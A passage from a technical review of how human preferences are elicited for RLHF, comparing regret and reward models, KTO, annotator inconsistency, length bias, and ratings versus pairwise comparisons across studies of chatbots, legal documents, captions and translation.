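If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the person says 6. When the model includes some confusion between recent changes in pitch, it reproduces the known tendency of people's answers to lean towards the previous tone and away from earlier ones. Annotators rarely learn the "correct" rating for the previous response, so they would have to work from their own rating of it, and errors could build up.

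Scott Brown, Marley and Lacouture disputed the claim in 2007 that absolute memories play no part in the task. Chatbot answers also differ from tones in that an annotator can check some of them against facts. An annotator who knows that Paris is the capital of France can mark "Lyon" as wrong without seeing another answer. Relative judgment is more likely to matter for qualities that an annotator can't check this way, such as tone or thoroughness.

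Seeing two items together sometimes reverses a preference. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the first or $20 for the second. Hsee argues that everyone knows a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so only students who saw both had a standard for judging the number of entries.

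All the students named a price, so the reversal came from what they could see, not from a difference between rating and choosing. Neither condition is clearly right for chatbots. Users normally see one answer, so a side-by-side comparison may reward a difference they would never notice. But it may also draw an annotator's attention to a missing warning about side effects, which matters to users even if they don't notice it.

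### Regret and the best possible result

For behavior that unfolds over several steps, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed a specific standard, which is the best result that was possible from the same starting point. They studied people who watch two short clips of an agent in a game and say which they prefer. Most earlier work assumed that people add up the rewards within each clip and prefer the higher total. Knox and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with less regret. In a game without chance, this is

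regret(clip) = V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the total reward that perfect play would collect from that position onward. The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret(2) − regret(1))

Suppose each move costs 1 point and the agent starts six moves from its goal. In the first clip it moves two steps closer, and in the second it moves two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the older model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 and the second has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. The negative of regret has the form r − s, where r is the total reward in the clip plus V*(end), and s is V*(start).

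Knox and colleagues compare each action in a game of chance with the best action available at that moment, ignoring luck. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

To test the model, the researchers taught people recruited online to drive a delivery van around a grid in a game. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars in the game, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

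| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Total reward in the clip | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

A loss of 0.57 corresponds roughly to giving people's actual choices a probability of 57%, and a loss of 0.62 to 54%. The improvement is modest, but a second analysis supports it. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more. The researchers had also collected some of the clips to help the older model. When they trained agents on small samples of the preferences, the regret model produced near-perfect driving more often, although both models did so with enough data.

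Everyone in this experiment had learned the rules of the game and knew what the van was supposed to do. They didn't always know the best route, but they agreed on what would make a route good. Annotators who judge a poem or a piece of advice may each imagine a different best answer, so we can't infer from this experiment whether they share a standard.

### Why the standard drops out for two complete answers

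When annotators compare two complete answers to one prompt, V*(start) is the same for both. If the conversation ends after the answer, nothing more can be gained or lost, so V*(end) is zero. No chance comes in, because the text appears exactly as the chatbot wrote it. The difference in regret is then

regret(B) − regret(A) = (V*(x) − r(x, B)) − (V*(x) − r(x, A)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again. Pairwise comparisons can't show whether annotators judge each answer against the best possible one or use no standard at all, because both assumptions predict the same choices.

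The result changes if the conversation continues. An answer such as "Is this for an adult or a child?" gives the user nothing yet, but it may lead to a much better second answer. An annotator who prefers it is taking into account V*(end), which differs between the two answers, although V*(start) still cancels.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but developers assume they judge by reward. The trained model then estimates the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. If the estimate were perfect, using it as a reward would do no harm, because the best policy would stay the same.

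But comparisons don't determine the constant, so the best actions may not score exactly 0. Suppose a chatbot's best replies score 0.5, and a developer trains it to maximize the total score over a conversation. Ten of these replies total 5 points and two total 1, so training favors longer conversations. If the best replies score −0.5, training favors ending the conversation early.

Simulated agents in small grid worlds made both kinds of mistake. In 1,080 training runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximized the total of the learned scores with agents that always took the highest-scoring action. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the task should end and whether going in a circle earned a positive or negative total. Adding examples in which the task was already over and nothing more could be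 earned moved the scores towards the right level but didn't fully correct them.

The chatbot training methods the paper discusses, including the one used to train ChatGPT, avoid this problem because they treat each reply as a separate decision, and the constant doesn't affect those decisions. The problem would return if developers used the same scores to plan whole conversations.

### Telling annotators which standard to use

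If annotators supply their own standards, a developer could tell them which one to use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with a similar delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each clip's total reward or its regret while they chose. Others first learned to calculate one of the two quantities. In a third experiment, the researchers changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgments by total reward, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgments by regret.

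Showing people a quantity or teaching it to them clearly moved their choices towards it. Changing the question had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for total reward. The training experiment had only ten people in each group and the question experiment had nine, so smaller effects would have been hard to detect.

In a follow-up, participants learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged clips from a different game, set in space. Training in total reward carried over, but training in regret had no measurable effect on people's choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. They also note that untrained participants already judged by something close to regret, so the training had less room to change their choices. Writing down a standard may therefore be enough when it is simple, but a complicated one may need practice on the actual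 task, though none of these experiments asked people to judge text.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, applied regret to language models that reason in steps. They argue that people judge a half-finished solution by where it seems to be heading. In their method, RePO, the score of a step is

α × log(π*(step) / π_ref(step)) − α × D

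where π* is the best policy, π_ref is the starting model and α sets the scale. The first term is the same as in direct preference optimization. D measures how far the rest of the solution is likely to depart from what the best policy would write, given the model that wrote it.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO won 55.1% of the length-adjusted comparisons in AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model picks the better answer, compared with 32.9% for direct preference optimization. Models trained with RePO also learned, without seeing examples, that incomplete solutions are worse. In a test with a smaller model, the researchers added 30,000 pairs in which a correct solution beat a version with its ending cut off. Direct preference optimization's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed at about 80%.

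These results show that regret is useful for training, but not that people judge by it. Language models wrote the answers, the preference data were synthetic, and the mathematics labels came from checking which solutions were correct. KTO, a method based on a quite different standard, did about as well. It won 52.3% of the AlpacaEval 2 comparisons and scored 63.9% on another test, Arena-Hard, where RePO scored 60.1%.

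### KTO and its reference point

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) takes its standard from prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people think of an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less the further they are from that point, and losses typically hurt about twice as much as equal gains please.

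KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains a language model on single answers with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". It skips the reward model and uses the same kind of implied score as direct preference optimization:

r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The score is positive when training has made the answer more likely. With z as the reference point, the value of an answer is

σ(β(r(x, y) − z)) if the answer is desirable

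σ(β(z − r(x, y))) if it is undesirable

and training raises the average value. By default the method gives gains and losses equal weight, so it doesn't include the idea that losses hurt more.

The reference point z is the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting model, which equals the average score of the current policy's answers. A desirable answer therefore has to score higher than the model's own average. Calculating z exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch. This standard is convenient for training, but no annotator chose it, and it is the same for every prompt in a batch.

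Removing z lowered the trained model's accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on the school mathematics problems and from 52.6% to 49.0% on a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. But these tests measure a model's skill, so they can't show whether people judge answers against anything like z. The labels also came from comparisons, with each winner counted as desirable and each loser as undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this assumption naive, since a losing answer may still be good.

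Their Theorem 4.2 applies more widely. They prove that the prompt constant affects how good the answers seem relative to a fixed reference point, even though it doesn't affect the best policy or any predicted comparison. Let the reference point be 0 and β be 1. If two answers score 2 and 1, their values are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(1) = 0.73, so both are gains. If they score −1 and −2, their values are 0.27 and 0.12, so both are losses. In each case, 73% of people prefer the first answer. A developer therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether users will be pleased or disappointed.

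The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the scores change. This makes sense if the reference point is set by something other than the scores, such as the quality users are used to from another product. But if it is the average score of the model's own answers, as in KTO, adding 3 to every score also adds 3 to the reference point, so the values don't change.

### Whether there is a stable judgment to represent

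The expression r − s assumes that an annotator has a value r for each answer. Some researchers doubt this and think people often form a preference only when someone asks for it.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested 50 people recruited online, who each read 20 pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one in each pair. On some trials, the next page displayed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, it secretly displayed the rejected answer instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People did not point out the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never pointed it out. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for being "specific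 and accurate".

People can miss a swap even if they have a preference. The page showed only one answer, without the letter A or B, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Someone who forgot the wording could still make the same choice again. Some of the people who didn't report the swap also gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen. To measure whether preferences are stable, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again.

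Another of Wu's experiments shows that unstable judgments can greatly shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores while leaving much of their order intact. Wu reversed random labels in the training data. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small reward model, while a larger model required about 33%. With 30% reversed, the small model still ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly.

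Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers help. The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had rated an identical answer inconsistently, and judged that in 57% of them the person had no real opinion. They had picked these cases because the ratings disagreed, so the 57% doesn't measure how often people give ratings without a real opinion.

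The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated one version of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and another version at 0.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't just random noise. But part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 can't be very inconsistent.

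All this evidence comes from ratings, so it doesn't separate an unstable r from an unstable s. Someone who compares a greeting with a brilliant essay in the morning and a rude reply in the afternoon could rate it 10 and then 100, and still prefer the same greeting every time in a direct comparison. This explanation is less plausible for the reactor requests, where a careless mistake or a misreading seems more likely. Researchers could test it by asking the same people to repeat both their ratings and their comparisons. If only the ratings changed, an unstable standard would be the likely cause.

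### Whose standard to use

Even a stable standard might belong to the wrong person. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, which means their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

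| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the developer would | Experts for facts, a cross-section of people for community views | A representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | Which answer fits company policy? | Is this true? Would most people find it offensive? | Should the system be able to say this? |
| How to treat disagreement | As error | As error about facts, but as information about community views | As something to settle by a fair procedure |

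How developers should treat strict annotators depends on which of these roles annotators have. If annotators extend the developer's judgment, unusual strictness is a mistake, and subtracting each annotator's average rating is a sensible correction. If the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, the strict annotators are part of that public, and the same correction removes some of the evidence. If annotators have authority, the correction takes away some of the say that strict annotators are entitled to.

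Comparisons never show how strict an annotator is. Someone who thinks a chatbot should refuse a whole class of requests can't express this by choosing between two answers that both comply. The usual format therefore suits developers who have already decided what is acceptable and only need help ranking the acceptable answers. It suits the authority role poorly unless annotators can also reject both answers.

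Training annotators to use one standard, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, also suits some roles better than others. It makes sense when the standard is the developer's own, but if annotators represent the public, it replaces the opinions they were there to give. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each. A company could then have doctors check medical claims, have trained staff apply its rules about tone, and ask a representative group how the chatbot should handle a political controversy. It would need to keep the three sets of scores apart, at least at first, because each would use a different standard.

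## Whether ratings and comparisons elicit the same judgment

Developers can collect human judgments by asking people to rate answers or to compare them. If both formats measure the same underlying quality, developers can choose between them mostly on cost, because they can turn ratings into preferences by checking which answer was rated higher. But if people apply different criteria in the two formats, a reward model trained on one will make errors in predicting the other, even with unlimited data.

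Ratings and comparisons can disagree even when people apply the same criteria, because people make mistakes. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B when they compare them, and ratings also favor A 73% of the time. A comparison and an independent pair of ratings will both favor A or both favor B in 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of cases. They will disagree in the other 39%, even though both formats measure the same thing. To find out whether the format matters, we need to check whether ratings disagree with comparisons more often than comparisons disagree with each other.

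### Ties and reversals

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the two answers in each pair and could call them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgments into one label per format and converted the ratings into preferences. The two formats produced different results on 59.4% of the pairs.

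The paper says that these verdicts can be contradictory, but most of them are milder than that. Adding up the cells of its table gives four outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favor opposite answers | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons produced opposite winners for only about one pair in seven. Both formats produced a winner for 41.5% of pairs, and the winner was the same in 66% of those cases (27.3% of all pairs). Ratings also produced more ties than comparisons, 40.8% against 30.9%. Some of the ties in ratings may come from rounding, since the paper describes averaging three people's ratings and rounding the result. Averages of 5.3 and 4.7 would both become 5.

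Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agree when they all make comparisons. They checked a fourth person's choice against the combined choice of the other three, gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Ratings and comparisons fully agreed in 40.6% of cases, and only one of them gave a tie in another 45.0%, so their agreement under the same rule is 63.1%. Changing the format therefore altered the verdict about as often as asking another person did.

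The difference in format may still explain some of the disagreement. The 63.1% agreement is between two labels that each combine three people's judgments, which makes them less noisy than one person's choice. If each person is right 73% of the time, a majority of three is right 82% of the time. Two such majorities would agree on 71% of pairs, while a majority and a single person would agree on only 65%. So we would expect the formats to agree somewhat more often than they did, unless the ratings were noisier than the comparisons. Because different people used each format, the data can't show whether the same person would judge a pair differently in each one.

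In a third format, people saw both answers together and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. If ratings and comparisons disagreed because people gave a number in one and made a choice in the other, these two sets of ratings should have matched more often. Seeing the other answer may matter more, as it did for the students who priced the music dictionaries. But the researchers didn't collect the separate ratings twice, so we don't know how much of the 58% is noise.

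The annotators' explanations suggest that people sometimes use different criteria when rating answers than when comparing them. In one case, the people who compared two answers chose the denser one because they found the other dull, while the people who rated the denser answer marked it down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people give denser answers higher ratings but prefer accuracy when comparing. The criteria therefore don't differ in a consistent direction across these examples.

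Language models' ratings and comparisons also disagreed often, on 58% of 42,000 pairs for GPT-3.5 and on 50% in a much smaller test of GPT-4. Only 8.9% of GPT-3.5's verdicts were reversals, because it gave even more ties than people did.

### Lawyers judging legal documents

Agreement between formats can't show which format is better, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, created documents whose order of quality they chose in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 tasks from a collection of realistic legal work, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in a motion. The prompt asked for work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including precision, completeness and nuance.

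The researchers recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer either compared three documents in all possible pairs or scored each document with a rubric, a list of specific things that earn or lose points. The lawyers alternated between the two formats from task to task, making 1,530 comparisons and giving 1,539 rubric scores in total.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
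|---|---|---|
| Judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Average rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |

Comparisons matched the intended order more often than ratings did, by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6), but both formats did only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The rank correlations look far more dramatic because they measure how well pooled judgments match the intended ranking. For each task, the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments into one ranking of the three levels and scored it against the intended ranking, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal.

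Pooling judgments can turn a small advantage in accuracy into a large one. Each pair of levels in each task had 17 comparisons on average. If errors are independent, the majority of 17 comparisons is right 93% of the time when each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, but only 64% of the time when each is right 54.2% of the time. The actual pooled results were close to this. Across the 30 tasks, pooled comparisons put "good" above "intermediate" in 93% of cases, "excellent" above "good" in 83%, and "excellent" above "intermediate" in 97%. Average rubric scores gave the same orderings in 60%, 53% and 57% of cases, respectively.

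Someone ranking a few systems with many judges can rely on the pooled figures, but when a developer collects one judgment per pair, as in much preference data, the labels match the intended order about two-thirds of the time.

Adding judges also can't fix a rubric that omits what makes one document better than another. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria that award points, documents from different levels tied about three-quarters of the time. The better document got more points in 13% to 14% of cases and fewer in 10% to 12%. Total scores still varied widely, so the rubrics separated documents, but mostly for reasons unrelated to intended quality. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of 84 items concerned one of the six intended respects, and most of those concerned completeness.

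A rubric also differs from the ratings in the rest of the debate. Bansal and colleagues' workers gave each answer one number for its overall quality, while the lawyers checked a list written by someone else. The experiment with lawyers therefore changed both whether people saw a second document and whether they judged the document as a whole. A lawyer who gave each document a single mark out of 10 might have done better than the rubrics, but the researchers didn't test this.

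Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels for the same task made the same choice 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the documents. If each lawyer independently had a 66.9% chance of choosing the higher level, they would agree 55.7% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The agreement rate therefore shows no sign of shared judgment beyond the general tendency to favor the higher level.

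### How much of the preference was for length

The documents that Claude wrote at higher levels were also longer. An "excellent" document was typically twice as long as an "intermediate" one, and a judge who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

The timing suggests that the lawyers didn't read every word. In half of the pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other. At about 240 words a minute, reading those extra words alone takes two and a half minutes, longer than the median comparison. (Each document appeared in two of a lawyer's three pairs, so the later comparisons needed less reading.)

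To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues reversed the length difference between paired documents. They kept the "excellent" document and had the model rewrite the lesser one to be longer by the same number of words. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the lesser one 600, the target for the new version was 1,400. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these changed pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

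The researchers split the original preference into a part linked to length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that reversing the lengths changes only the sign of L:

before: 70.3% = 50% + Q + L

after: 43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the preference above chance. The model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if the documents were equally long. The share due to everything other than length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

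The 66% is a share of the lawyers' preference for the better documents, not of the lead that comparisons had over rubrics. Calculating how much of that lead depended on length would also require rubric scores for the rewritten documents. Rubrics might reward length too, since a longer document is more likely to mention each item on a list.

The result also does not prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the rewritten documents may have gained useful content as they grew longer. But the lawyers chose the better document 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, which suggests that they used length as a shortcut. If the extra words had been valuable in themselves, we might expect several hundred more of them to help more.

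### Length and stated priorities in ratings

People reward length when they rate answers as well as when they compare them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, the dataset in which some people rated the same chatbot answer inconsistently. Participants scored up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. After adjusting for other features and for which model wrote the answer, scores were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length and 3.7 points higher for each standard deviation increase in relevance to the prompt. However, participants could easily have compared the answers to a prompt while rating them.

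The 1,396 participants had also said beforehand how much they valued seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. This is a third way to elicit a judgment, since people describe what they want in general without seeing any answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether these statements matched the ratings.

The researchers first measured each quality by features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names for factual content. People who said they cared more about a quality gave the matching feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the answer. With this measure, people who gave a quality higher priority rated models with a reputation for it more highly, by an average of 0.93 points per standard deviation.

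The text features were poor measures of what people perceived. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, but the density of numbers and names barely affected how factual an answer seemed. Someone can therefore sincerely value facts and still reward length.

More specific statements better predicted how length affected ratings. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their later ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. A developer who wants to know whether users like long answers would learn more by asking about length than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

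### Irrelevant features and coarse scales

The rewritten legal documents may have differed in substance as well as length. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tried to change only the style, and used language models as judges. Each judge first chose between pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a collection of test conversations. The researchers then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts or correcting any mistakes. The new version won 35% of the time when the judges compared the answers directly, but 9% of the time when they rated each answer from 1 to 7. All four judges, which had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, showed a similar difference.

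The researchers also built a dataset of 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the instructions. In one test, both answers followed all three, and the only intended difference between them was style. The judges gave both answers the same rating in 85% to 93% of these cases. When they compared the answers directly, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although ties were allowed. In the comparisons, then, the judges favored an answer for its style despite being told to consider only the instructions.

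Ratings may seem more robust in these results only because a rating scale misses small differences. A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never change a verdict and would call every equal pair a tie. That judge would score perfectly on both measures without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

A less extreme scale has the same advantage. Suppose the losing answer in each pair seems between 0 and 2 points worse than the winner, with every gap in that range equally common, and an assertive tone makes the losing answer seem 0.5 points better. A judge who compares the answers directly will change the verdict whenever the original gap was below 0.5, which is 25% of the time. If the same judge instead rates each answer separately and rounds to a whole number, this 0.5-point boost can raise a rating by at most one point. A lower-rated answer can then tie with the other but not overtake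 it, so no win turns into a loss even though the judge is just as susceptible to tone.

We can't tell how much this affected the 9%. The paper describes the ratings as whole numbers from 1 to 7, but also says that the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Such averages would rarely be exactly equal, so the tie figures must come from whole numbers. The flips might have been counted using either the whole numbers or the averages.

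A further test by Tripathi and colleagues helps show whether ratings were robust only because they were coarse. One answer followed all three instructions, while the other broke one, two or three of them. Ratings and comparisons both generally identified the better answer, whereas ratings that were robust only because they were coarse should have missed these errors. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, the comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions. The ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

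So a coarse scale can't be the whole explanation, at least for errors a judge can check against a list. But breaking one of three instructions may lower an answer's rating by a full point, which is visible even on a coarse scale. The test doesn't show whether ratings would also reflect a slightly clearer explanation or a more persuasive argument, which are closer to the differences the legal rubrics missed.

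Yang and colleagues also gave their legal documents to eight AI judges, and comparisons did better than rubric scores with all eight. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons and 46.5% of rubric scorings. But the better document was nearly always longer, so a judge that strongly favored length would score as high as one with excellent legal judgment. The penalties in the rubrics also counted against the better documents. GPT-5.4 gave them more points for what they included but deducted more for their faults, and the deductions more than cancelled the gain in its rankings.

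Comparisons are also weak evidence of one fixed quality for each answer, because the order of two answers can depend on a third. In a separate test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 models ranked three answers to a prompt, and replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. When each answer is rated alone, the other candidates can't affect its rating.

### Image captions and paintings

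Comparisons improved agreement between people in one small 2026 study and seem to have reduced it in another. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions described images. The participants rated ten captions from 1 to 5, compared ten pairs of captions for different images, and compared ten pairs for the same image. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and left out ties.

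| Format | Agreement between participants | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 85% | 10.2 seconds |
| Comparisons between images | 95% | 9.5 seconds |
| Comparisons for one image | 90% | 9.5 seconds |

The 95% figure is high largely because the questions were easy. In earlier ratings by other people, the captions in those pairs differed by an average of 2.6 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.2 points for captions of the same image. The ten captions in the rating task differed by 1.4 points on average, so comparing captions of the same image was probably about as hard as the rating task, but people agreed somewhat more often on the comparisons. With only ten questions per format, however, a few unusual items could account for the difference.

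The comparisons between images are also relevant to Sun and colleagues' proposal to compare answers to different prompts, which they tested only with a simulated annotator. The participants had little difficulty comparing captions for unrelated images, at least when one caption was clearly better. Whether a caption fits its image is fairly factual, so people may find it harder to compare a cover letter with an explanation of photosynthesis.

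In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study with paintings. Five people rated ten paintings for beauty and for how much they liked them, and also made ten comparisons. A comparison took 10.7 seconds on average, about 60% less than the 27.3 seconds for a rating. With captions, comparisons saved less than 10% of the time, perhaps because people had to read twice as many.

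For the paintings, however, participants agreed with each other less in comparisons than in ratings. In the paper's tables, agreement between any two participants averages 72% for the preferences implied by their ratings but only 52% for their direct comparisons, barely above chance. The figure for ratings is somewhat inflated, because the researchers discarded pairs that a participant had rated equally, and these are likely to be the closest ones. Each figure for comparisons is also based on just five pairs per category. Bethi and colleagues conclude that neither format is better for everyone.

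Agreement is also a doubtful measure of success for paintings, because if two people have different tastes, a format that captures those tastes more precisely should make them disagree more. For captions, where there is usually a better description, higher agreement is more likely to mean fewer mistakes. Judging chatbot answers involves both taste and accuracy, so a format that improves agreement about accuracy could still be a worse way to find out which tone people like.

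### The change of format in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have dealt with the same choice for much longer. For years, annotators for the annual competition between translation systems at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranked up to five translations of the same sentence. Agreement between annotators was often low, and the rankings showed which system was ahead but not whether any of the translations were good.

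In 2017 the organizers adopted direct assessment, in which people score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. They standardized each person's scores to correct for strict and lenient annotators. In a trial the year before, direct assessment and ranking had put the systems in very similar orders. This is consistent with the effect of pooling the lawyers' comparisons. Two formats can give different results for many individual sentences and still produce the same ranking of systems after thousands of judgments.

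As the systems improved, overall scores became less reliable for telling them apart. Researchers at Google found in 2021 that professional translators who marked each error and its severity ranked systems quite differently from crowd workers who gave overall scores. In 2024 the conference moved to error span annotation, a compromise in which people mark the errors in a translation and then score it from 0 to 100. Annotators who have just marked three serious mistakes can base a low score on those mistakes rather than on a comparison with the previous translation.

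When scores proved too crude, the field therefore kept them and gave people a more careful way to arrive at them, rather than returning to ranking. This suits translation well, because the source text sets a standard for what the translation should say. Open-ended advice has no such text, and the legal rubrics show how a list of criteria can fail when experts can't easily write down what makes a document good.

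### More sensitive or more easily distracted

Comparisons respond to smaller differences than ratings do. Defenders of comparisons see this as greater sensitivity to quality, while critics say that comparisons magnify trivial differences. The results so far fit both views, because most experiments measured the response to quality or to an irrelevant feature, but not to both in both formats.

A simple model shows what they would need to measure. Suppose a judge's response to a change in an answer is

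response = k × (change in quality + w × change in the irrelevant feature)

Here k is a format's sensitivity to any difference, and w is how much the irrelevant feature counts compared with quality. Counting changed verdicts can't separate the two, because an assertive tone changes more verdicts if either increases.

Researchers can separate them by testing both kinds of change in each format. They could start with one answer and make three more versions, one with a factual error, one with a more confident tone, and one with both. The same people would compare some of these versions and rate others. Dividing the effect of the tone by the effect of the error removes k and leaves a ratio that depends only on w. If this ratio is the same in both formats, comparisons are only more sensitive, and developers lose nothing by using them. If it is higher for comparisons, they exaggerate the importance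 of tone.

The ratings should use a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, and the researchers should measure the average change in score instead of counting reversals, so that rounding doesn't hide small effects. Some people should judge the same items twice in the same format to show how much disagreement is ordinary noise. The error has to be one that an independent check can confirm. Otherwise the researchers would need ratings or comparisons to decide which version was better, and the result would depend on the format they chose.

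Yang and colleagues came close to this with the reversed lengths. For comparisons, the effect linked to length was 13.3 points and the remaining effect was 7.0, a ratio of about 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 16. The ratio for rubrics is unknown because no lawyer used one to score the rewritten documents.

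## How the training target changes the reward model

After choosing which answers to show people, developers have to decide whether the reward model should learn to predict a rating, the winner of a comparison, or both the winner and how clear the win was. To compare these targets fairly, researchers have to keep the prompts and answers the same. They can then measure fidelity, which is how well a reward model reproduces the human judgments it stands for. They need separate checks for order, acceptability and the gaps between scores.

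### The same answers, rated and compared

Wang and colleagues collected HelpSteer2-Preference to make such a comparison possible. The same annotators rated both answers to a prompt and then compared them. Each preference has a strength m of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments, then removed pairs on which annotators still disagreed widely or had no overall preference. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

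The models that learned from ratings used the squared-error loss. For comparisons, the researchers tried three losses. If Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, these are

Bradley-Terry loss = −log σ(Δ)

margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δ)

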